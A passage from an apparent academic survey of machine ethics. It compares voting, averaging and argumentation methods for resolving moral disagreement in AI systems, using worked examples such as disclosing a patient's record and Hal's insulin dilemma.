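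Ecoffet and Lehman make the stakes count again by measuring the spread over all the decisions the agent can expect to face. Suppose that the welfare and autonomy positions have the same amount at stake in every request, while the confidentiality position is indifferent to nine requests in ten and objects to the tenth as strongly as it does here. The confidentiality position's typical spread is then much smaller, so its rescaled score for disclosure becomes −6.3. The weighted total is −0.5, so the assistant should withhold the record. Whether the brother gets the record now depends on what other requests the hospital sends to the same program, which seems strange.

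### Voting inside a learning agent

Ecoffet and Lehman designed their methods to give theories *proportional say*, which means that a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on its units. In *Nash voting*, a separate learning program represents each theory. Each program has a budget of votes for the whole episode, which it can spend for or against any action at each step. The agent multiplies each program's votes by its theory's credence and takes the action with the highest total.

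Multiplying the budgets by the credences instead would bring back the problem of splitting theories. Suppose that a vote of strength $v$ uses $v^2$ of a theory's budget, and that deontology has a credence of 0.4 and utilitarianism 0.6. They can then cast votes of strength 0.63 and 0.77, so utilitarianism wins. If someone divides deontology into two versions with a credence of 0.2 each, each version can cast a vote of strength 0.45, and together they win with 0.89.

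The experiments used small grid worlds with between one and ten people on the main track. When there was only one decision to make, each program put all its votes on its preferred action, and the theory with the higher credence always won, no matter how many people were on the track. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the programs had no information about how serious the second would be, they saved some of their votes if the first was minor.

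Nash voting also failed to produce a compromise. In one version of the trolley problem, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. Utilitarianism favoured pushing and deontology favoured doing nothing, but diverting was a tolerable second choice for both. Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never selected diverting. *Variance voting*, which rescales scores by their typical spread, selected it when the credences in the two theories were fairly close.

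The same thing can happen with the patient's record. Suppose the assistant could give the brother a short summary, which the three positions score at +4, +3 and −1. Its expected choiceworthiness is +2.2, far above the +0.2 for the full record. But no position ranks the summary first, so a vote that counts only first choices will not select it.

Variance voting has a different weakness, which is that adding an option ruled out by every theory can change the decision. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the trolley problem, which harms a vast number of people and is never the preferred choice under either theory. Its presence changed many decisions from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. Suppose, similarly, that the assistant could also post the patient's record online. This scores −200 under the welfare and autonomy positions but −20 under the confidentiality position, where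 it is only twice as bad as telling the brother. The spread of scores under the first two positions becomes so large that their rescaled scores for disclosure shrink to about +0.05 and +0.04, while the confidentiality score is still −1.22. As a result, the assistant now withholds the record.

Some defect of this kind is unavoidable. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule for three or more options can guarantee all of the following, unless it simply obeys one predetermined voter:

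- if every voter prefers one option to another, the other does not win;
- adding a further option does not change which of the existing ones beats which.

Expected choiceworthiness satisfies both conditions without a dictator, but only because it uses information about how the theories' scales compare, which rankings do not contain. The theorem also does not rule out choosing a theory at random, with a probability equal to its credence. However, an agent that does this often enough will eventually act on a theory with 0.1% credence, even if the result is catastrophic according to every other theory.

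These experiments illustrate the properties of voting methods but give little evidence of how a deployed system would behave. Ecoffet and Lehman ran each variant once and wrote the theories' scores by hand. In a realistic setting, a program would also have to recognise which events count as harm or as a broken rule.

### Credences that depend on the situation

Szabo and Modgil argue that credences from surveys about simplified dilemmas shouldn't carry over unchanged to real situations. For example, a robot with little computing power cannot predict consequences reliably, so it should give less weight to theories that depend on such predictions. They allow the adjustment to differ from one action to another.

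A small firefighting robot can save either a patient or a stock of insulin that many people may need. Act utilitarianism, with a credence of 0.6, scores the insulin at 1 and the patient at 0. Two-level utilitarianism, which uses rules where they exist and calculations of consequences otherwise, has a credence of 0.4 and scores the insulin at 4 and the patient at 3. Scoring the insulin requires calculation under both theories, so both receive the same penalty for unreliable calculation and the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. For the patient, two-level utilitarianism uses a rule about saving lives, which needs no calculation, so its credence rises to 0.87. The average scores are 2.2 for the insulin and 2.61 for the patient, so the robot saves the patient even though both theories score the insulin higher.

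Szabo and Modgil defend this result as a variant of Simpson's paradox. For example, every department of a university can admit a higher share of its female applicants than of its male applicants while the university as a whole admits a higher share of men. This can happen if women apply more often to departments that reject most applicants. The analogy seems weak, because admission rates have a natural zero and moral scores may not. If we subtract 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's scores, they become 1 and 0. The theory still scores the insulin higher by the same amount, but the averages are now 1 for the insulin and 0 for the patient, so the robot saves the insulin. With ordinary credences, subtracting a constant from a theory's scores lowers every option's average equally, so the choice stays the same. When credences are adjusted separately for each action, designers must match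 the theories' zero points as well as their units.

### Averaging 1.3 million voters

Designers can also skip moral theories and ask people directly. An early example is Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They used data from Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors an autonomous car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups it should sacrifice. The data contained 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. Their method has four steps:

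1. Collect people's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Learn a model of each person, with a weight for each of 23 features, such as the number of victims, whether they were crossing legally, and how many were elderly, pregnant or dogs.
3. Average everyone's weights to get a single summary model.
4. In an emergency, choose the available outcome that the summary model scores highest.

The last step was a fallback, for cases where every technical way of avoiding the accident had failed and the law gave no answer.

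Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, once there is a summary model, it hardly matters which voting rule the car uses. Any rule that treats voters alike, treats outcomes alike, and never penalises an outcome for gaining support will accept the outcome with the highest score. But the averaging has already settled the disagreements between voters. Suppose two people's models favour outcome A by 1 point each, and a third person's favours B by 3 points. The summary model favours B by a third of a point. If the three models voted instead, with the random variation the method assumes in people's choices, A would get about 56% of the vote.

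To check how often this matters, the researchers compared the summary model's choices with a vote among models of individual people. They used the Borda count, in which an outcome gets one point from each voter for every outcome ranked below it. Across 3,000 test cases, the two methods agreed 98.2% of the time with two outcomes to choose from and 95.1% with ten. Averaging is therefore a good shortcut for a vote among the models, but the test didn't measure whether the models match what people think, much less whether the choices are morally right.

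The individual models may be unreliable, because each estimates 23 weights from only 14 answers. In a simulation with ten features, the method picked the correct winner 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% of the time with 100. The problem of scales also arises here. The method assumes the same amount of random variation in everyone's answers, so people who answer very consistently get larger weights and have more influence on the average.

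### What a tally leaves out

The two positions behind the 0.7 for disclosing the patient's record both rely on her consent, so they are not independent. If she signed the form under heavy sedation, neither position has a basis for disclosure. The tally doesn't show this shared reliance, but the argument graph in the next section does, because it represents her consent as a single premise.

A tally also gives every vote the same weight, whatever the reason for it. Two nurses might vote against disclosure, one because she thinks medical records should never leave the hospital, and the other because she has seen the brother threaten the patient. The tally counts their votes equally, even though the threat is a fact that could change the minds of people who voted the other way.

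Szabo and Modgil similarly criticize most work on moral uncertainty, including their own framework, for representing theories "thinly", as scores or rankings that leave out why a theory supports an action. They suggest adding dialogue and argument so that a user and an assistant can discuss which considerations matter in the case at hand.

### The case for voting

Methods that compare reasons need information that people may be unable to agree on. When Anna and Boris disagreed about whether saving a child outranks keeping a promise, default logic could represent their arguments but not guarantee a resolution. A vote requires only each person's conclusion, not an agreed ranking of reasons.

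Voting also treats people equally, which argument may not. Someone who can't explain her moral view, or who argues badly, has as much influence on the result as a professional philosopher. This matters for a public system because the people it affects most are not always the best at arguing.

Voting also has the practical advantage of always producing an answer, provided that someone has chosen a rule for more than two options and a way to break ties. This matters when there is no time to finish a debate, such as when a car's brakes fail. Individual mistakes may also cancel out in a large electorate, as Noothigattu and colleagues hope, although a prejudice that most voters share will not.

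Designers can use both votes and reasons. Noothigattu and colleagues propose adding ethical and legal principles to their system over time and voting only when the principles don't settle the matter. In the case of the twins who had each been promised dinner, the reasons left two acceptable options, and a vote between them would do no harm.

### Three kinds of aggregation

Averaging the scores of moral theories and counting people's votes solve different problems, and designers can easily confuse them. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish three kinds of aggregation:

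- *Value aggregation* combines the considerations that bear on an option into an overall value. The welfare position's score of +5 might combine +7 for the help that the brother can give with −2 for the patient's embarrassment.
- *Uncertainty aggregation* combines evaluations across different possible facts and different moral views, weighted by their probability.
- *Social aggregation* combines the preferences or judgments of different people.

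Their formula for uncertainty aggregation is

$$u(a) = \sum_{(c,v)} \Pr(c,v)\, v(a,c),$$

where $c$ is a possible context and $v$ is a moral view. Expected choiceworthiness is the special case in which the context is certain. The general version can take account of the doubt about the patient's consent. Suppose that, if the consent is invalid, the three positions score disclosure at −2, −6 and −10. The average is then −5.6, against +0.2 if it is valid. If the chance that the consent is valid doesn't depend on which position is correct, the assistant should disclose the record only if it is more than about 97% sure of the consent. So averaging can handle a premise that several positions share, as long as somebody has noticed it and supplied the extra scores.

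Baum and Slavkovik also divide a machine's moral reasoning into three stages. In moral *evaluation*, the machine identifies what matters and how it bears on each option. In moral *assessment*, it works out which options are permitted. In moral *decision*, it selects a permitted option and carries it out. Value aggregation belongs mainly to evaluation, while uncertainty can arise at any stage. Social aggregation fits naturally in the decision stage, for instance when stakeholders choose among permitted options, but work on AI alignment often uses it in place of the earlier stages too.

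An average score of +0.2 becomes a verdict only through assessment, a step that is easy to overlook. If the assistant must always choose the option with the highest score, it must disclose the record. If every option that scores at least zero is permitted, it may also withhold the record. In Baum and Slavkovik's example, a program must decide whether to censor a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. On one way of scoring the considerations, censoring the post has one point in its favour and leaving it up has two. A rule that requires two points permits only leaving it up, while a rule that lets any negative consideration veto an option may permit neither.

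### Whether voting avoids moral commitments

Baum and Slavkovik argue, as Seth Baum did earlier, that social aggregation still requires moral commitments, although its attraction is that it seems to let designers leave moral philosophy to the public. Someone has to decide who counts as a stakeholder, how to represent and weigh their views, and which procedure to use.

Some of these choices might be harmless technicalities rather than moral choices. We can test this on the patient's record by changing one choice at a time.

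| Design | Result |
|---|---|
| Credence-weighted vote | Disclose, 0.7 to 0.3 |
| Average of the scores | Disclose, +0.2 |
| Average, with the confidentiality scale doubled | Withhold, −2.8 |
| Average, after surveying a group with 0.05 more credence in confidentiality and 0.05 less in welfare | Withhold, −0.55 |
| Confidentiality ranked above the other positions | Withhold |
| The patient decides | Disclose |

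The last row reflects what Amartya Sen called *liberalism*, the condition that some matters are for particular individuals to decide. Baum and Slavkovik think that it matters for machines, although Sen showed that no procedure can always satisfy it together with certain other reasonable conditions. In the tally, her consent counts only through the positions that give it weight, though one might think that it should settle the matter because the record is hers. Anyone who includes the brother's or the hospital's views in the vote has rejected that idea, perhaps without realizing it.

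Baum and Slavkovik's claim therefore holds in this case. It has less force when the positions agree. An agent would save the drowning child under nearly every method in this section, so the choice of method matters little morally there. But designers use aggregation because people disagree.

Moving a commitment from a moral theory to a voting rule can also be worthwhile. People who will never agree about confidentiality may agree that everyone should get one vote, and a short voting rule is easier to inspect and criticise than a whole moral theory. Their agreement wouldn't necessarily give the result democratic legitimacy. Baum and Slavkovik don't reject social aggregation, but they want designers to state its assumptions and keep them open to revision.

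They add that the relocation is often opaque. This is less true of Noothigattu and colleagues, who described their features and averaging rule and asked whether a car should consider a victim's gender or profession at all. The criticism applies better to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. Training merges the raters' preferences into one model, often without anyone presenting or defending this as a voting rule.

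## Settling moral disagreement by comparing arguments

The tally of positions on the patient's record did not show that both positions in favour of disclosure relied on her consent. *Abstract argumentation*, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, can account for such a shared weakness because its results depend on which arguments attack which, not on how many people support each side.

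### The patient's record as an attack graph

An *argumentation framework* is a graph whose nodes are arguments and whose arrows are attacks. Suppose there are four arguments about the record:

- **A:** Disclose it, because she consented and her brother can help her.
- **B:** Disclose it, because she consented and the decision is hers.
- **C:** Do not disclose it, because medical records should stay inside the hospital.
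- **D:** She withdrew her consent yesterday.

A and C attack each other, as do B and C, because nobody can both disclose the record and withhold it. D attacks both A and B because it contradicts a premise they share, and nothing attacks D.

A set of arguments *defends* an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. To find the *grounded extension*, we start with the arguments that nothing attacks and keep adding whatever the accepted arguments defend:

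1. Nothing attacks D, so we accept it.
2. D attacks A and B, so we reject them.
3. Only A and B attack C, and D attacks both, so D defends C and we accept it too.

The grounded extension is {C, D}, so the assistant should withhold the record, although two of the three original positions favoured disclosing it. Adding two hundred more positions that relied on her consent would not change this result, because D would attack them too.

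If we remove D, every remaining argument has an attacker, so the procedure has no argument to accept first and the grounded extension is empty. We can instead look for *preferred extensions*, which are sets whose members don't attack one another, which counter every attack on a member, and which can't be enlarged without breaking one of these conditions. There are two, {A, B} and {C}. The first counters C's attack by attacking C, and the second counters the attacks from A and B by attacking them. One supports disclosure and the other opposes it, so the disagreement remains unsettled, even though one side has two arguments and the other has one.

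New arguments can also undo a verdict. Suppose a nurse discovers that the withdrawal form concerned a different record. This gives us an argument E that attacks D. We then have to reject D, and A, B and C regain the status they had before anyone mentioned the withdrawal. The preferred extensions are {A, B, E} and {C, E}.

### How much this proves against voting

The example shows that a procedure can use the relations between arguments to reach a verdict that the majority opposes. It doesn't show that voters would have got the case wrong, because if they had heard about the withdrawal, the two whose positions relied on consent would presumably have changed sides, making the vote three to nil.

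The graph has the more modest advantage of being easier to update. When a new fact comes in, someone only has to add one node and two arrows, whereas a vote would require every voter to work out what the fact implies and vote again. The graph also records which arguments were defeated and why. But this works only if someone has written down the premises properly. If a designer had entered A as "Disclose it, because her brother can help her" and left out the consent, D would attack only B. The preferred extensions would then be {A, D} and {C, D}, and the assistant would be unable to choose between them even though everyone knew that consent had been withdrawn.

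A single false argument can also distort the result more than it could in a vote. An argument that nothing attacks enters the grounded extension whether or not it is true. If D were a clerk's typing mistake and nobody had time to challenge it, that one mistake would defeat any number of arguments for disclosure.

### The Jiminy advisor

The arguments in the hospital graph were given in advance. In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) describe a component that generates arguments from the moral views of a device's stakeholders, such as its manufacturer, its users and the law. They reject both majority rule and a fixed ranking of stakeholders as ways of combining these views.

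Since the stakeholders can't answer questions each time the device has to act, they supply norms in advance. A *regulative* norm creates an obligation when certain facts hold. A *constitutive* norm makes one thing count as another, as when a signature counts as a contract. A *permissive* norm provides an exception to an obligation. The program builds arguments by applying the norms to the known facts. An argument for a permission can defeat an argument for an obligation, but not the reverse, because otherwise exceptions would have no effect.

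The paper's main example is a smart speaker that collects its users' data and discovers a serious danger to society. The stakeholders have supplied six norms:

| Stakeholder | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Law | the manufacturer made the speaker | the speaker should comply with the law |
| Law | the manufacturer does business in Norway | it should comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation |
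| User | the speaker collects data | it should protect its users' privacy |
| User | the speaker finds a threat | it should report the threat |
| Manufacturer | the speaker finds a threat | it should collect data without permission |
| Manufacturer | the manufacturer has registered in Norway | this counts as doing business there |

The example also specifies which conclusions conflict. Protecting privacy and complying with the law attack each other, as do protecting privacy and collecting data without permission. Collecting data without permission and complying with the GDPR also attack each other. Protecting privacy attacks reporting the threat, and collecting data without permission attacks complying with the law, but these attacks run only one way.

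Taken separately, the law's arguments support complying with the law, the manufacturer's support collecting data, and the user's support protecting privacy. (The user's own argument for reporting the threat loses to the one for privacy.) Each pair of stakeholders is in conflict, and the program has three ways of trying to resolve this:

1. It puts all the arguments into one graph. There are then two preferred extensions. One tells the speaker to collect data and report the threat, and the other tells it to protect privacy. Complying with the law is in neither of them, because it has no answer to the attack from collecting data.
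2. It pools the norms, so that one argument can use norms from several stakeholders. The manufacturer's norm establishes that the company does business in Norway, and the law's norm then requires it to comply with the GDPR. Neither stakeholder could derive this alone. The new argument attacks collecting data, which makes complying with the law defensible again. But now there are three preferred extensions, so the dilemma has got worse.
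3. It ranks the stakeholders by context. One rule says that the law outranks the manufacturer when a device collects data. Another says that the law outranks the user when there is a threat, and a third reverses this when there is none. Attacks on a higher-ranked stakeholder's arguments now fail, and one extension remains. The speaker should comply with the law, comply with the GDPR and report the threat.

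Liao and colleagues use preferred extensions because grounded ones often yield no recommendation. In this example, once the arguments are in one graph, the grounded extension contains no obligations until the program ranks the stakeholders.

The final recommendation is odd because the speaker complies with the GDPR, a data protection regulation, but declines to protect its users' privacy. This follows from the list of conflicts, in which protecting privacy is incompatible with complying with the law but compatible with complying with the GDPR. The example is meant to show how the method works, not what a speaker should do, but it also shows how much the recommendation depends on that list.

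In a variant of the example, pooling the norms is enough to settle the disagreement. Liao and colleagues replace the norm about the GDPR with one that permits companies doing business in Norway not to protect users' privacy. This permission and the manufacturer's norm together defeat the user's argument for privacy. According to the paper, this leaves only one preferred extension, in which the speaker should comply with the law and report the threat.

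This result seems to contain a mistake. It holds only if the permission to neglect privacy also defeats the argument for collecting data, but nothing in the list of conflicts supports that attack, and such a permission gives little reason against collecting people's data. Without the attack, the paper's definitions still give a single extension, but it supports collecting the data and reporting the threat, and no longer includes complying with the law.

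### Whether ranking the stakeholders compares reasons

The first two methods work on the arguments themselves. Ranking the stakeholders instead means that once the rule about threats applies, every argument from the law outranks every argument from the user, whatever its content. We can test this by reversing that rule so that the user outranks the law when there is a threat. The arguments about privacy and danger stay the same, but the speaker now has to protect privacy, comply with the GDPR and leave the threat unreported.

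Some reasoning remains, because the ranking rules apply only in certain circumstances, and the stakeholders' norms can affect whether those circumstances hold. Liao and colleagues also prevent a stakeholder from gaining priority just by classifying the facts in its own favour. There can also be good reasons to defer to a source, and Horty's default logic can include those reasons as further rules. Liao and colleagues, however, assume that someone outside the Jiminy advisor has already supplied its ranking rules. If the user asks why the law overrode privacy, the answer is that the law had more authority, which explains the decision but doesn't address the user's argument.

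Liao and colleagues suggest that in sensitive applications the program could stop at the earliest stage that resolves every dilemma, so that it ranks stakeholders only as a last resort. They also think later stages generally give better recommendations, but this seems doubtful for the last stage unless the rules for ranking stakeholders are good.

Even the ranking may leave several extensions. The program could then let the device choose or, as Liao and colleagues suggest in an extended abstract of the paper, fall back on defaults set in advance. Although designers must identify the morally sensitive situations before releasing the device, Liao and colleagues argue against settling every dilemma at that stage, because stakeholders can change during the device's lifetime and it is easier to add or remove one set of norms than to redo all the decisions. They also acknowledge that, beyond the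 obvious engineering difficulties, the shortcomings of any such approach are hard to evaluate so far.

### Values and audiences

We can rank the values that arguments appeal to, instead of ranking the people who make the arguments. In *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon use arguments of a fixed form: in these circumstances, we should perform this action, which will bring about this result and so promote this value. They list seventeen critical questions that an opponent can ask, such as whether the circumstances are as described, or whether the action has a side effect that harms another value. An unfavorable answer to one of these questions is an attack on the argument.

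In a *value-based argumentation framework*, an attack fails if the audience prefers the attacked argument's value to the attacker's. An *audience* is a person or group with a particular ranking of values, so different audiences can accept different arguments in the same graph. Statements of fact have the value "truth", which every audience ranks highest because people can choose what they find desirable but not what is true.

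Suppose argument A about the patient's record promotes welfare, B promotes autonomy and C promotes confidentiality, while D is a factual argument against A and B. Without D, an audience that ranks confidentiality first accepts only C. A and B, the two arguments for disclosure, don't combine to outweigh it, much as Max's two aunts didn't combine under a ranking of single reasons. If D is true, every audience has to accept C and D, because a fact defeats A and B however the audience ranks the values.

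Atkinson and Bench-Capon apply the method to a dilemma from legal scholarship. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die without it. His neighbour Carla, also a diabetic, has some at home, but Hal doesn't have permission to enter her house. Jules Coleman argued that Hal may take the insulin but should compensate her. George Christie replied that Hal would be justified in taking it even if he had no money, so he has no obligation to compensate her when he can.

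The model has two values for each person, life and freedom, and a person loses freedom by running out of money. The arguments that an audience accepts depend on who has money:

| Who has money | Hal may justify taking the insulin if | The argument for compensating Carla succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | his life ranks above hers | never, because he can't pay |
| Only Carla | his life ranks above her freedom | never, because he can't pay |
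| Only Hal | his life ranks above her freedom | her life ranks above his freedom |
| Both | his life ranks above her freedom | her freedom ranks above his |

If neither Hal nor Carla has money, Carla can't replace her insulin, so one objection to Hal taking it is that she may die. This objection succeeds unless the audience prefers Hal's life to hers. If Carla has money, she can buy more insulin, which defeats the objection for every audience. The only remaining objection is that she would have to spend her money, and it fails for anyone who values Hal's life more than her money.

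The table also makes it easier to see where Coleman and Christie differ. Christie is right that Hal's justification for taking the insulin doesn't depend on compensating Carla, except perhaps when neither has money. But if only Hal has money, Carla may die unless he compensates her. The argument for compensation then succeeds for anyone who ranks life above freedom, which supports Coleman. Christie's inference from the case where Hal has no money to the case where he does fails because different objections apply in each.

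Atkinson and Bench-Capon think that a morally correct audience ranks life above freedom and treats the two people equally. This audience rejects taking the insulin when neither has money, because Hal's life is not preferred to Carla's and so the attack succeeds. But the verdict seems to depend on the attack running only one way, from the argument about Carla's death to the argument for taking the insulin, with no attack back from the argument about Hal's death. If the attack ran both ways, there would be two preferred extensions and no verdict. Elsewhere in the paper, a fair legislator is indifferent between the two deaths. The graph therefore contains a presumption against taking other people's things, which may be a good one but isn't in the ranking of values.

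In practice, Hal doesn't know whether Carla has money. If he has none himself, he can't tell whether an impartial audience would let him take the insulin. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call taking it "excusable" in these circumstances. If he left it and she turned out to have money, he would have died to spare her the cost of replacing it.

### Objections with hindsight

Hal doesn't know a fact that somebody else knows, but often nobody knows how an action will turn out, and an agent needs to compare objections to outcomes that haven't happened yet. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed *hypothetical retrospection*, in which you imagine looking back on your decision from each of its possible outcomes and ask whether you could still defend it.

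Suppose you can have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If you toss the coin and lose, you end up with nothing, but you can still say that an even chance of the holiday was worth more than an apple. If you take the apple, you have no such defence for passing up the chance. So you should toss the coin, and you can conclude this without deciding how many apples a holiday is worth.

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turn this into an algorithm. For each possible outcome of each action, the program creates an argument that the action was acceptable, given that it led to this outcome with this probability. An outcome of another action attacks that argument if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

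1. Did this outcome violate a moral principle that the other outcome did not?
2. Did this action have a greater probability of violating the principle than the other action?

The second question allows for bad luck. For a utilitarian theory, the two questions are whether the other outcome was better and whether the other action had a higher expected utility. An action's *acceptability* is the total probability of its unattacked outcomes, and the program chooses the action with the highest acceptability. Both questions use each theory's own units, so nobody has to put the theories on a common scale.

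The test case is a university library's recommendation system. A student starts revising the night before a test, and the system notices that all the other students have borrowed the same book. Recommending it would help her but would use their data without permission. If the system recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that she uses it. She passes with probability 0.7 if she uses it and 0.3 otherwise, and there is a 5% chance that the others find out. Kolker and colleagues tried five sets of moral considerations:

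| What matters | Expected utility, recommending against ignoring | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Passing (+1) | 0.54 against 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing (+1), others finding out (−1) | 0.49 against 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing (+1), others finding out (−5) | 0.29 against 0.30 | Ignore |
| Passing, with others finding out immeasurably worse | Not on a single scale | Ignore |
| Passing (+1), plus a ban on misusing data | 0.54 against 0.30 | Ignore |

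In the first four tests, the system makes the choice that comparing expected utilities would recommend, provided that one harm is treated as too bad for any amount of passing to outweigh. In the fifth, two theories disagree. Every outcome of recommending the book violates the ban, so recommending it has an acceptability of 0. Ignoring the book is open to a utilitarian objection if the student fails, which happens with probability 0.7, so ignoring it has an acceptability of 0.3. The system therefore ignores the book.

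The size of the stakes does not affect that last result. Suppose passing the test were worth a million instead of one, perhaps because the student's life depended on it. The same arguments would attack one another, the acceptabilities would still be 0.3 and 0, and the system would still not mention the book. Because the method avoids a common scale, it counts a grave objection and a trivial one the same.

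The worked example also doesn't match the algorithm as printed. When the two theories yield objections to opposite sides of the same comparison, the algorithm seems to drop both objections, which would give ignoring the book an acceptability of 1, while the example keeps them. The choice is the same here, but whether opposing objections should cancel out is another moral question, and a programmer can build an answer into the code without anyone noticing.

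Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that combining incompatible theories may produce the worst of both worlds. They also acknowledge that immeasurably important outcomes take priority however improbable they are. For example, if a trip to Hawaii were immeasurably more important than apples, even a tiny chance of the trip would outweigh a lifetime's supply of apples.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* extends the procedure to sequences of actions and gives probabilities for Hal's case. If Hal steals the insulin, the probability is 0.6 that he and Carla both survive, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies, and 0.1 that both die. If he waits two hours for his next delivery, he survives with probability 0.16. Suppose these are his only options and the 2023 procedure applies a utilitarian theory and a rule against stealing, with neither ranked higher. Stealing breaks the rule in every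 outcome, so its acceptability is 0. Waiting is open to objection only if Hal dies, so its acceptability is 0.16. Under this procedure, Hal should therefore wait, even though waiting has 0.84 expected deaths and stealing has 0.5. If stakeholders rank saving lives above the rule, as the later framework allows, he should steal.

### Whether the parties need a shared ranking

The main objection to settling moral disagreement by comparing reasons is that the comparison depends on a ranking that the parties may not share. The Jiminy advisor ends up ranking stakeholders, value-based argumentation ranks values, and Hal's survival depends on a ranking of theories. People who disagree about the patient's record probably also disagree about how much confidentiality matters, so a method that needs them to agree on that first requires the agreement it was supposed to produce.

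One reply is that many bad arguments fail however the values are ranked. The patient's withdrawal defeats both arguments for disclosure whether or not autonomy outranks confidentiality. Exposing an inconsistency doesn't require a ranking either, because the objection relies only on the person's own views. Suppose the person who defends C gave another patient's record to a sister last week in similar circumstances. He has to find a relevant difference between the cases or give up his claim that records should stay inside the hospital.

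This reply assumes that people can agree on what the facts are. But people may agree that the patient signed a form under heavy sedation and still disagree about whether that counts as consent. Liao and colleagues use the term "normative conflict" for a disagreement about how to classify a situation, which they distinguish from a dilemma about what to do. Ranking facts highest doesn't settle a normative conflict, because each side will claim that its classification is a fact.

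Another reply is that people may need to agree on only part of a ranking. Anyone who ranks life above freedom will accept Hal's taking the insulin in three of the four situations, regardless of whose life they think matters more. Sometimes people can reach the same conclusion without agreeing on any part of the ranking. Suppose one nurse ranks welfare above confidentiality and confidentiality above autonomy, while another has the reverse ranking, so they disagree about every pair of values. For the first nurse, A defeats C, which leaves B without a successful attacker. For the second, B defeats C, which defends A. If D is left out, both nurses accept {A, B} and would disclose the record.

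Some conflicts will remain unresolved. If neither Hal nor Carla has money, or if the parties disagree about whether confidentiality outranks both other values, inspecting the graph further won't help. A designer can then hold a vote, leave the decision to the patient, or refer it to a member of staff. The objection seems right to say that comparing arguments can't replace these procedures, but it is less convincing as a case against comparing arguments first, because a vote is better held after D has come to light. How much this helps in practice depends on how many real disputes come from factual disagreements or inconsistencies, which we can't learn from examples that researchers have built by hand.

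### Letting a language model judge the arguments

A machine might not need an explicit ranking if it could judge directly which of two arguments is better. Language models can produce such judgments about arguments written in ordinary prose, without anyone having to draw a graph. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tested whether training a model to argue well about moral dilemmas also improves its judgments.

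One study took 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature and used a logic solver to check that each was a real conflict, meaning that the character could fulfil either duty but not both. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, argued about each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, including Kantian and utilitarian ethics. For every dilemma and perspective, the model wrote eight answers and judged them in pairs, with each pair judged in both orders, and training rewarded the answers that won.

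The model was a fairly good judge of arguments to begin with. When its preference didn't depend on the order of the two arguments, it agreed with human raters 78.5% of the time. Agreement was 93.3% where the raters had the strongest preferences but only 55% where they were nearly tied. The model also left a third of the pairs undecided, mostly because its preference changed with the order. A larger model with about 31 billion parameters left 10.7% undecided but was hardly more accurate on the rest.

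After training, the model was more consistent but not more often right:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed with the order of the options, in ambiguous cases | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Siding with whoever told the story, from both sides of a dispute | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picking the right moral of a fable, out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

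The reward seems to have favoured a particular style. Of the stylistic features the researchers measured, words such as "must" and "should" were most strongly associated with winning. The trained model used more of these words and fewer words such as "because" and "though", which introduce reasons and concessions. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that a model can become more consistent without its moral judgment improving. The trained model was tiny by 2026 standards, so a larger one might do better. But the experiment is a reason to be careful about replacing a disputed ranking of values with a model's opinion of which argument is stronger, because that opinion may partly reflect how firmly the argument is worded.

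Language models may be more useful for finding considerations than for judging them. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, wrote a prompt that makes a model name a protagonist, list everyone with a stake in the decision, describe the consequences two steps ahead and state what it doesn't know before it recommends an action. They tested it on four models with 100 everyday dilemmas. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, up to 31% of a model's answers named at most one person with a stake. The prompt reduced this to under 1%. The share of answers that mentioned no uncertainty fell from as much as 72% to between 1% and 24%, depending on the model. An attack graph can only include arguments that someone has thought of, so a longer list of affected people could help its designers, though a longer list isn't necessarily better.

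Cooper and Velásquez also had models with different positions respond to a moderator's compromise. They take the models' acceptance to show that the models revise their positions when the moderator addresses their objections. If this interpretation is right, argument is working as it should, but a model that sides with whoever is telling the story might accept a compromise for other reasons. One could check by having the moderator answer the objections badly and seeing whether the models still accept the compromise.

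## Building reason-based reasoning into an artificial agent

Default rules and attack graphs produce verdicts, but a robot also has to act on them. Many researchers train robots and other agents by reinforcement learning. The agent receives a reward after each action and learns a *policy*, which assigns an action to each state of its surroundings. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. The usual way to make such an agent moral is to base part of the reward on the moral effects of its actions, for instance by adding points for rescuing people and subtracting points for hurting them.

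### What a reward can represent

Knoks and Slavkovik ask which of their four families of normative terms apply to the parts of this design. They start with an agent whose reward represents its own interests, and argue that a separate moral reward would work the same way.

| | Good, bad | Right, wrong | Fitting, unfitting | A reason for or against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An action in a given state | yes | yes | yes | no |
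| A policy | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A reward | yes | no | no | yes, with difficulty |

An action can be bad in itself and still good as part of a longer plan. For example, wading into cold water may bring the agent a negative reward, but it belongs to the best policy if it leads to a rescue. The best policy determines which actions are right. Rewards can't be right or wrong, because they come in degrees.

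The difficulty in the last column arises because an action usually has more than one reason for or against it, but only one reward. Suppose that saving the drowning child earns 100 points and breaking the promise loses 10, so the agent receives 90. It would also receive 90 for a rescue worth 90 points that broke no promise. The total doesn't show whether the agent broke a promise and owes a friend an apology. A designer could record the 100 and the 10 separately, but the agent would still learn from the total.

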